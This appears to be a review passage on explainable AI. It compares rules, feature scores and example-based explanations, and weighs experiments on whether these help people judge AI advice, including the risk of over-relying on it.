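In abduction, people look for the most likely reason for something, and they may stop at the first one that sounds right. A long bar beside "ten months in the job" suggests that Carla cannot hold down work. She might equally have left a worse job for a better one, and the bar would be the same length.

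Carla's rule can mislead an officer who forgets that it describes only the model's prediction and so deduces that she will default. Because the rule leaves so little to work out, people may also accept the answer without thinking about it.

In a second paper, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues studied stock trading. They add that people can use an explanation to accept or reject advice only if it prompts the right style of reasoning, and they expect a confident AI to produce more consistent explanations. On this view, the best kind of explanation depends on the task and the AI's confidence, as it did in their experiments. A more direct test would try to cause each error separately, for instance by giving some people unrepresentative neighbours and others a precise rule for a wrong prediction.

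Kinds of explanation don't match reasoning styles as closely as the table suggests. For text, Cau and colleagues class highlighted words as abductive, but a display that spells out how words contribute to the answer as deductive. A feature-based explanation could therefore be either, depending on its design.

People also don't always reason in the way an explanation is meant to prompt. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 students think aloud as they predicted a model's output. When the screen showed how important each feature was, some students recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important features, which is closer to induction than abduction. When it also showed the direction of each feature's effect, all the students added up the scores. The students learned the model's answer after every case, so they had more past cases to recall than a loan officer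 might.

Overgeneralising is not limited to people who see examples. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites research on category learning which found that looking for an explanation could weaken learning by leading people to generalise too far.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, assume that people weigh effort against reward, often unconsciously, when choosing whether to defer to the AI, do the task alone or check the AI's answer. They reject the view that over-reliance is an unavoidable human bias. Deferring takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Its effect should be greatest when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow and the reward for a correct answer is large.

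Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Highlighting its proposed path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it, and no better than showing the prediction alone. In one version, the path turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

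Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer and always finding the correct exit would raise the expected bonus by 10 cents at the higher rate, but by only 0.2 cents at the lower one.

A short rule takes the least reading, since the officer has only two conditions to compare with Carla's application. Feature bars give three scores. Three neighbours give nine feature values, three predictions and three outcomes, which the officer has to compare with one another and with Carla's application. With eleven features, as in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, there would be eleven bars, or 33 feature values for three neighbours. A rule could still be short, unless the application is near the model's dividing line.

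This order does not hold for every task. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) suggests that examples take more effort to use when each case is larger, so three to five tweets may be manageable but a single scientific paper may be too much. People can take in two photographs of birds at a glance. Whether the explanation stays on the screen also matters. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that people had more trouble applying rules from memory than with the rules in front of them, but that this was not true of feature weights. The rules in that study were decision trees covering the whole model, which are harder to remember than an anchor with two conditions.

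However, an explanation can be easy to read without making the prediction easy to check. The officer can quickly learn from Carla's rule why the model predicts default, but not whether she will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell from SHAP scores and some example-based explanations whether a prediction is true. If reading effort is what matters, the rule should do best on loans, followed by the bars and then the neighbours. If the effort of checking the prediction is what matters, all three may fail to help, or neighbours shown with their true outcomes may help most, even though they take longest to read.

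Casolin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between features, which people find easier to use, and examples, which may be better at showing that a prediction is unreliable. In their experiment, examples seemed to make the model easier to understand, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that easier explanations reduce over-reliance.

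The mazes were also unusually favourable to the theory. Each had one correct exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall. In other experiments, the theory could account for almost any null result unless researchers separately measure how much effort the task and the explanations require. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not reduce over-reliance in Bansal and colleagues' study because one task was too easy and the explanations in the other were too complicated.

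In their fifth experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and fewer credits for a maze with one. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one. The same method could measure how much people value feature bars, similar examples and rules.

### Verifying the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to mathematical puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. In their view, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully, because an unfaithful explanation is still useful if it proves the answer correct.

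Whether people can use an explanation to verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as on the explanation's form. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the next paragraph. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but not that the path is the shortest.

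Feature scores rarely let a person verify a prediction. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, such as when it predicts that a loan applicant will default because she is new to her job, and she then repays. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a loan officer who notices one still has to judge the application from scratch. The scores are most useful when they expose a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.

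With an anchor, the officer can check that Carla meets the conditions, but this confirms only what the model predicts. The officer could use a rule to verify the answer if the question were about rules, such as whether an application complies with the bank's written lending policy.

Examples are most likely to help in recognition tasks, where a person can, for instance, compare a bird with photographs of known species. Even so, Fok and Weld classify the nearest neighbours in an image experiment by Taesiri and colleagues as not allowing people to verify the AI's prediction. Showing people the neighbours led to complementary performance in that experiment, but so did showing only predictions and confidence scores. Elsewhere in their paper, Fok and Weld cite the same experiment as evidence that explanations can reveal glaring errors, so their position on examples is not entirely clear.

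No explanation can verify a loan prediction, because the outcome lies in the future. If the theory is right, adding feature bars, neighbours or rules to the model's prediction and confidence should not help the officer and model together outperform either alone. A reliable gain from neighbours on loan decisions would therefore count against the theory.

The main difficulty is that nobody has measured verifiability independently. Fok and Weld's survey sorts past experiments by whether their explanations allowed verification, and this sorting matches the results perfectly. The match would be stronger evidence if people who did not know the results had done the sorting. The survey also contains little about rules, because it lists Alufaisan and colleagues' experiments with anchors under feature importance. It counts only complementary performance as success, so it ignores smaller gains.

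### Learning categories from rules and cases

Psychologists have long debated whether people sort things into categories by learning a rule, by forming a prototype and comparing new things with it, or, as exemplar theory holds, by remembering individual cases and comparing new ones with those. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) describes an early test of exemplar theory by Medin and Schaffer in 1978, in which 32 people's judgements depended on how closely a new item resembled the cases they had learned and how many of those cases it resembled. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) notes the same division between cases and prototypes in example-based explanations, where some methods search all the training cases and others reduce them to prototypes.

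*CoAX* uses a standard formula for exemplar theory, the Generalized Context Model. If all the cases are equally fresh in memory, it becomes:

probability of "default" = total similarity to the cases labelled "default" ÷ total similarity to all cases

Similarity is e^(−α × distance), where α controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With α set to 1, Carla's three neighbours at distances of 0.14, 0.24 and 0.65 have similarities of 0.87, 0.79 and 0.52. Only the third defaulted, so an officer who weighted the true outcomes by similarity would put her chance of default at 0.52 ÷ 2.18, or 24%. If the screen showed the model's predictions instead, the first and third would count as defaults and her chance would be 64%. The same neighbours could therefore lead the officer to overrule the model or agree with it, depending on which labels the screen showed.

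The theories also suggest that the best explanation changes with practice. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda with 14 items that differed in six ways. Prototype models fit people's choices better for the first five blocks of 56 trials, but the advantage then disappeared. Newcomers to a task might therefore gain more from prototypes, and experienced people more from individual cases.

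Which kind of explanation helps more should also depend on the structure of the data. *Rules or Weights?* links feature weights and rules to two ordinary ways of thinking, weighing factors and sorting by rule. When 340 people had to predict or change a model's output, weights helped most with wine quality, where the features had roughly separate effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less simple. At Carla's bank, the job and the loan interact, so the rule should help more than the bars.

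Combining cases and rules may work better than using either alone. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) draws on a model of memory in which cases are easier to recall and apply when general knowledge explains them. Based on another model, it adds that people should see exceptions. For example, an officer could see Carla's rule together with her nearest neighbour, who met both conditions and repaid.

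It may also help to match the kind of explanation to the way the model generalises. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, found that standard neural networks generalise from examples more than from rules. Similar examples might therefore describe such a network better than an if-then rule does, though a better description of the model does not make its predictions more accurate.

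Applying this psychology to AI advice is a large extrapolation. In the experiments, people learned categories from many cases, whereas a loan officer may look at only three similar cases, chosen by software, to make a single decision. The theories also describe how people sort things, including their mistakes. If people naturally judge by resemblance, showing them similar cases may make the decision feel easier without making it more accurate.

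### Where the accounts predict different winners

The logical-style account mainly predicts which mistakes people will make. The other four imply the following winners:

| Task | Knowledge of the task | Cost of checking, judged by reading effort | Verification | Category learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neighbours with true outcomes | Examples | Rule | None | Rule with exceptions, if features interact |
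| Loans, neighbours without true outcomes | Features or rule, if the officer knows lending | Rule | None | Rule, if features interact |
| Identifying birds, neighbours labelled with their species | Examples | Examples | Examples, if the likeness is clear | Examples |
| Checking an application against a written policy | Rule | Rule | Rule | Rule |

If examples worked best for identifying birds, all four accounts could explain it, so the result would not distinguish them. A more informative experiment would show two groups of loan officers the same neighbours and predictions, but give only one group the neighbours' true outcomes. If knowledge from outside the model is what helps, the group with the outcomes should make better decisions. If reading effort matters most, that group should do slightly worse, because it has more to read. If only verification helps, the two groups should do equally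 well, since neither can verify whether Carla will repay.

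## Experiments in which people predict the model or rate the explanation

Testing these theories properly means having people make decisions, but many studies use easier tasks instead. In forward simulation, people predict what the model will output for a case. In counterfactual simulation, they predict its output after a change to the case, or look for a change that would alter the output. In rating and preference studies, they rate explanations or choose the ones they prefer.

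The substitute tasks are popular partly because they are easy to run. Students and online workers can do them without knowing anything about lending or medicine, and the researcher needs no true outcomes because the model's own output is the right answer. The tasks also test directly whether people learn how the model behaves, which is what LIME, SHAP and anchors describe. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that can't help people predict a model under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Fok and Weld would disagree, because they think an explanation that misdescribes the model can still help a person check its answer.

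Simulation tasks, in which people predict the model's output, don't test whether people can judge if that output is right, which is what a loan officer with the output already on the screen needs to do. They also change how people behave. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making a real decision.

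### Anchors against LIME

The claim that rules work better than feature scores goes back to the paper that introduced anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student worked with two models, one predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 and the other whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. The students saw ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other.

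Participants were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in this study is the share of answers, excluding "I don't know", that were correct.

| Model and explanations seen | Precision | Cases answered | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Income, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
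| Income, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two photographs. With anchors, their precision was 93.0% for the first photograph and 98.9% for the second, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME.

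Anchors were clearly faster to use, and the students who saw them were better at judging when not to answer. But precision excludes the cases that a student skipped. After one anchor for the income model, students answered 43% of the cases and got all of them right. After one LIME explanation they answered 89%, getting about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong. If the students had tossed a coin for every case they skipped, anchors would have come out ahead after one explanation of the income model (72% against 66%) and after two of the rearrest model (71% against 64%). LIME would have led in the other two comparisons, by 81% to 73% and by 77% to 62%. The advantage of anchors therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A loan officer, for example, has to decide every application and cannot skip the uncertain ones.

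Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. All but two expected to be more precise with anchors than with LIME, and those two were also more precise with anchors. Rules also helped people in a test of understanding by van der Waa and colleagues, and people rated them highly in a study of process monitoring.

Alufaisan and colleagues chose anchors for their decision experiment because of the high precision in this earlier study, but found that anchors did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone.

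### A stricter test of five methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised the anchors study on two grounds. Students could score well by guessing the true answer, because the model was usually right, and the "I don't know" option favoured explanations that apply to very few cases. In Hase and Bansal's own tests, people had to answer every time, and the model was wrong on half of the cases. They also tested people on different cases from the ones used in the explanations, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, and anyone who saw one for the test case could read off the answer.

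They tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, using two neural networks. One classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from census records. The explanations were LIME, anchors, a prototype method, a "decision boundary" method that changed the case step by step until the prediction flipped, and a composite display that combined the other four.

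In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They went back to the same 16 cases, now with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test they saw a case, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. In both tests, the change between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations:

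| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Film reviews, both tests | Income records, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
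| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant, one for LIME on income records and one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one would be significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were also wide, between about 8 and 13 points either way. On the income records, LIME led anchors by 6 points, but the margin on each figure was about 9. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that rules beat feature scores, but it doesn't show the opposite.

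The result for prototypes is also hard to attribute to examples alone. The prototypes came from a separate neural network built to classify by resemblance, so the students in that group were predicting a different model. Their screen also listed the features that made the case similar to the prototype.

Anchors can be little help when a case changes, because they identify words that are enough to keep a prediction in place, while predicting the effect of a change often requires knowing which words are necessary. The network judged one of the film reviews positive, and its anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed a few others, and the prediction became negative. The anchor covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no clue to what would happen without it. LIME did no better here, because it gave tiny weights to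 the words whose replacement flipped the prediction. After seeing explanations, students got this item right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its prediction. On income records, LIME had the highest average (5.4) and prototypes the lowest (4.2). Hase and Bansal checked whether students did better in the counterfactual test on the items whose explanations they rated more highly. They found no evidence of this, although a modest link is possible. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records.

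### Feature weights against decision trees

Hase and Bansal hid the explanations while people made their forward predictions, and some students found it hard to remember what they had learned. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues made memory part of the experiment. Their 340 participants saw explanations of the whole model rather than of single predictions. Some saw a weight for each attribute and had to multiply each weight by the attribute's value and add up the results. Others saw a decision tree with two or three levels. A hybrid group saw weights on some trials and the tree on others. All the explanations agreed with the model on 90% of the cases shown.

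Each participant did 40 forward trials, seeing the model's answer after each one. They then did 40 counterfactual trials, trying to flip the model's prediction by changing a single attribute. The explanation was on the screen in only some of the trials.

In the forward task, the tree was better for mushrooms while it was visible, at 78.7% against 65.6% for weights. Weights were better for wine, at 72.3% against 63.9%, but the paper reports this advantage only when the explanation was hidden. Hiding the tree lowered scores by 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. In the counterfactual task, people flipped the wine prediction 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree, but the formats did not differ significantly for mushrooms. The paper reports no task in which the hybrid clearly beat both other formats.

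To explain these results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of the user's reasoning. They first asked 24 students to think aloud, and found seven strategies. In the forward task, students with weights either did rough arithmetic or judged by the sign of each weight and how high the attribute's value looked. Students with the tree followed it from the top. In the counterfactual task, students worked the arithmetic backwards, adjusted an attribute by intuition, moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made before.

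CoXAM simulates a person using these strategies in three stages. The first is memory. Each weight, threshold or branch is an item with an activation level, and the simulated person recalls it only if this level is high enough:

activation = ln(Σ 1 ÷ √t) − mismatches + random noise

Here t is the time since each earlier use of the item, and mismatches are differences between the item and what the person is trying to recall. Without noise and mismatches, an item used 4 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.51. An item used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.30 and is easier to forget. Following a two-level tree from memory takes seven successful recalls in a row: an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, and then the answer. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, all seven would succeed only 48% of the time, whereas a person who forgets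 one weight can still use the others.

The second stage turns what the person has read or recalled into a decision. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

evidence = |sum of the contributions| ÷ sum of |each contribution|

where a contribution is a weight multiplied by the attribute's value. Contributions of +6, +3 and −1 give 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, which is a clear case. Contributions of +6, −4 and −1 give 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09, which is close to a toss-up. The stronger the evidence, the faster and more reliable the simulated answer.

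In the third stage, CoXAM picks a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

value of a strategy = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time

A person with a high γ is in a hurry and accepts more errors. CoXAM learned to make this choice by trial and error on other datasets. When it simulated the hybrid group on the wine dataset, it mostly followed the tree, which took 9.1 seconds. Judging intuitively from the weights was slightly more accurate but took 11.1 seconds.

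The simulation suggests that how well feature weights work depends partly on how people use them. On wine, where the numbers were large, simulated users got 73.3% right by feel and 48.1% by rough arithmetic. On mushrooms, they got 52.8% right by feel and 62.7% by arithmetic. A designer might therefore get better results from feature weights just by rescaling the numbers.

CoXAM's accuracy correlated with that of real participants at 0.91 in the forward task, across 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, and at 0.72 in the counterfactual task. But the researchers had tuned CoXAM to each of these participants beforehand, so the match shows that it can describe their behaviour but doesn't test whether it could predict how new people would use a new format. CoXAM also doesn't cover decisions. The paper notes that the simulated user would then need a second mental model, of the true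 outcomes, and some level of trust in the AI.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

People can learn a model's behaviour from an explanation only if it describes that behaviour reasonably well, and real feature scores are approximations. LIME's fit for Carla was off by 16 points for some altered copies. Baer and colleagues controlled such errors exactly to test how much they matter. They showed 200 people jagged lines, each with a peak or a valley among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI put lines with the peak in Class A and lines with the valley in Class B. A heatmap over the line marked the stretch that determined the class, but people still had to notice whether the line rose or fell there.

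The four groups differed only in how much of the highlighted area was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap of heatmap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
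| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps at 70% and 55% than with a perfect heatmap. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people were already near chance at 70%. The effect of going from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, plausibly anywhere from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

The averages combine people who worked out the pattern with people who did not. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 75% right. A high score was not always a sign of understanding. Of the 23 high scorers, only 12 described the right pattern afterwards, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none, although some may have found it hard to put into words.

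Participants' sense of understanding the AI was a poor guide to how accurately they predicted it. In the group with the perfect heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% agreed, although their group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmap was perfect (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly almost none when it was not. Users of a real system normally cannot tell whether its heatmap is perfect.

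This makes it harder to compare formats, because if feature scores do worse than rules in an experiment, the reason may be that those particular scores described the model badly. The study tested only heatmaps and had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so learning how it worked was the same as learning the task, which isn't the case with a real model.

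### Which explanations people prefer

Participants in the anchors study preferred rules, but those in a much larger study preferred examples. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) collected 4,970 choices from 455 online workers. For each choice, a worker saw a case, the model's prediction and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. The study compared six types of explanation: LIME, SHAP, anchors, two kinds of heatmap designed for images, and similar examples from the training data.

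| Kind of data | Favourite | How often people chose it when it was an option |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects and animals | Examples | 89.6% |
| Heartbeat recordings (ECG) | Examples | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | Examples | 70.9% |
| Tweets | LIME | 70.4% |

This pattern fits the idea that people prefer explanations that are easy to take in. Anyone can see that two photographs both show a ship, or that two heartbeat traces have a similar shape. But a heatmap over a heartbeat trace means little to someone who can't read the trace, and the researchers doubted that the average participant could. For tweets, a few coloured words are quicker to read than several other tweets.

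The comparison was also uneven. LIME and anchors were not tested on sound or heartbeats because the researchers could not easily adapt them, and the two heatmap methods were used on data other than the images they were designed for. The study included no tables of data, so it has little bearing on loan decisions. More importantly, participants did not have to use the explanations for anything. Seeing similar ships makes the prediction "ship" look convincing, but examples would help people decide only if wrong predictions looked unconvincing.

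Preferences also vary with the situation, the person and the mental effort involved. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 698 people rank six written explanations of an AI's decision about them, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Two explanations described the most similar person with the same outcome, one briefly and one in full. Another listed all the causes. The other three contrasted the decision with a different outcome for someone else, for the same person in the past, or in a hypothetical case. Theorists often recommend contrasts as the most natural kind of explanation, but they were not the general favourite. Participants ranked the explanations while imagining themselves as the people affected. In that position, Carla might most want to know what would get her the loan, while the officer needs to know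 whether the model is right about her.

### Whether the results carry over to decisions

Buçinca and colleagues used nearly the same materials for a simulation task and a decision task. Both involved 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, participants saw an example-based explanation, which was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The researchers call this list deductive because the AI applies general knowledge about ingredients to the meal. The list is closer to a rule than to an example, but it is not an if-then statement like an anchor.

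In the simulation task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, other people saw the AI's recommendation with the explanation and judged the fat content themselves. The decision task also had one group with no AI and another with recommendations but no explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
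| More trusted and preferred when predicting the AI | Yes | No |
| More trusted and preferred when making decisions | No | Yes |
| Better for recognising the AI's errors when making decisions | Yes | No |

People preferred the examples when predicting the AI, but preferred the ingredient list when making decisions, even though it was worse for noticing errors. A designer who followed the preferences from the decision task would therefore have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors, and one who followed those from the prediction task would have chosen the better one only by luck.

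When the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four "similar" meals made the confusion visible, which suggests how the examples could help. Recognizing food, unlike deciding on a loan, is the kind of task where Fok and Weld expect examples to let people check an answer.

The reversal is good evidence that preferences can fail to carry over between tasks, but it comes from one pair of experiments with different participants. The explanations also changed slightly between the tasks. In the decision task, the text above them stated whether the similar meals or the ingredients exceeded the fat threshold. The simulation task left this out because it would have given away the answer. The finding about errors is based on few cases per person, because the AI made only six mistakes, three with each kind of explanation.

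## Decision experiments comparing features with examples

In a decision experiment, participants answer the real question themselves, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and researchers score their answers against the true outcomes. Several experiments have assigned some participants to see feature-based explanations and others to see examples, with mixed results. In the larger experiments on text and tables, participants who saw features did slightly better. With photographs, those who saw examples did better in some experiments but not in all.

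### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fakes. The AI, a linear model that gives each word a weight, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each participant did three practice reviews and then judged 20 more, earning 5 cents per review and another 2 cents for each correct answer. Each of the nine groups had 80 people, enough to judge every test review five times.

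The heatmap group saw the ten words with the largest weights in each review, shaded darker for larger weights. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have revealed the AI's answer to the groups that were not supposed to see it. The example group saw two labelled reviews from the training data, the most similar genuine one and the most similar fake one.

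| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Other groups saw explanations without predictions. Highlighted words improved accuracy by a small but significant amount compared with no help, while similar reviews produced no significant improvement. The gain from highlighting may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was a fake review with many highlighted "my"s, and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

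The weak result for examples counts against the idea that examples with true outcomes help people who don't know the task, since these participants did no better than chance without help. But the example group always saw one genuine and one fake review, so the labels alone couldn't help them. They had to judge which of the two the new review resembled more, which is hard with text. People who saw examples without a prediction also took longer, averaging 14.4 minutes compared with 8.3 minutes for those who saw the prediction and the accuracy statement.

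When participants saw the prediction, both kinds of explanation raised accuracy. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the heatmap than with examples, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gains do not show that either explanation helped people recognise the AI's mistakes. People with the heatmap agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of its right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. Someone who followed 78.7% of the predictions at random would have been right 71.2% of the time, so nearly all of the benefit came from agreeing more often with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes the same criticism of Lai and Tan's results. In that paper's experiment, showing people the model's confidence led them to follow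 it more when it was confident, but showing them explanations did not.

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words at random, and it too made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI. People agreed with the AI more often with the real heatmap (78.7%) than with the random one (73.4%), so the real heatmap's content had some influence. But of the two groups, only the one with the random heatmap followed right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. A later re-analysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), likewise found that random heatmaps improved decisions.

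People also agreed more with the AI when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the AI was correct 5 times out of 10. In this experiment, almost any information shown beside the prediction made people more willing to accept it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Lai and Tan's heatmap did not show the direction of each word's effect. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether direction matters. One group saw feature importance, which shows how much each feature matters to the model. Another saw feature contribution, which also shows which way each feature pushed the prediction. A third group saw nearest neighbours, a fourth saw counterfactuals, and a control group saw only the prediction.

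The comparison used two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. Each person judged 32 cases, some where the model's confidence was high and some where it was low, and answered before and after seeing the model's prediction. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

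Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, help them notice when it was uncertain, and lead them to trust it when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these aims. On the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not improve people's judgment of when to trust the model. In Casolin and colleagues' summary of the results on reliance, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but nearest neighbours did not.

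Domain knowledge is a plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks, which fits the theory that feature scores help only people who already know something about the task. Most people have some opinion about how much a defendant's three earlier arrests should count, but few could say whether an altitude of 2,900 metres makes spruce more likely. Domain knowledge would also explain why feature contribution did better than feature importance, because feature importance doesn't show the direction of an effect, and people can't object to a direction they don't see.

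The pilot measured how much people thought they knew, though, and someone can feel well informed about crime while holding mistaken beliefs about who reoffends. The two tasks also differed in ways other than familiarity. A stronger test would use a single task and teach half the participants about it first.

Wang and Yin's *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* extends this work, reporting three experiments and adding a more complex model. Even with that model, feature contribution met more of the aims than the other explanations when people knew the task. The benefit might have disappeared, because any summary of a complex model leaves more out and so has more error.

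### Twelve pictures of birds

Casolin and colleagues wanted to compare feature-based and example-based explanations while separating reliance on the AI from cases where people would have agreed with it anyway. A 26-person study by Chen and colleagues partly motivated this work. Its participants were more accurate with examples but found features easier to use. If each kind had its own strength, showing both might work better than showing either alone.

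The experiment had 274 participants: 95 online workers, 46 people on a university campus and 133 psychology students. Each person named the species of bird in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of every possible species. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 (58%). Participants knew only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person doing the task, and nobody learned their score until the end.

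One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The feature group also saw the photograph with SHAP highlighting on the parts that most influenced the suggestion. The example group saw the two training photographs that the AI's network processed most similarly to that photograph, without species names. The combined group saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
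|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Every group became more accurate after seeing the AI's suggestion, but adding an explanation of any kind did not increase accuracy further. The researchers might have missed the explanations' other effects if they had measured only accuracy.

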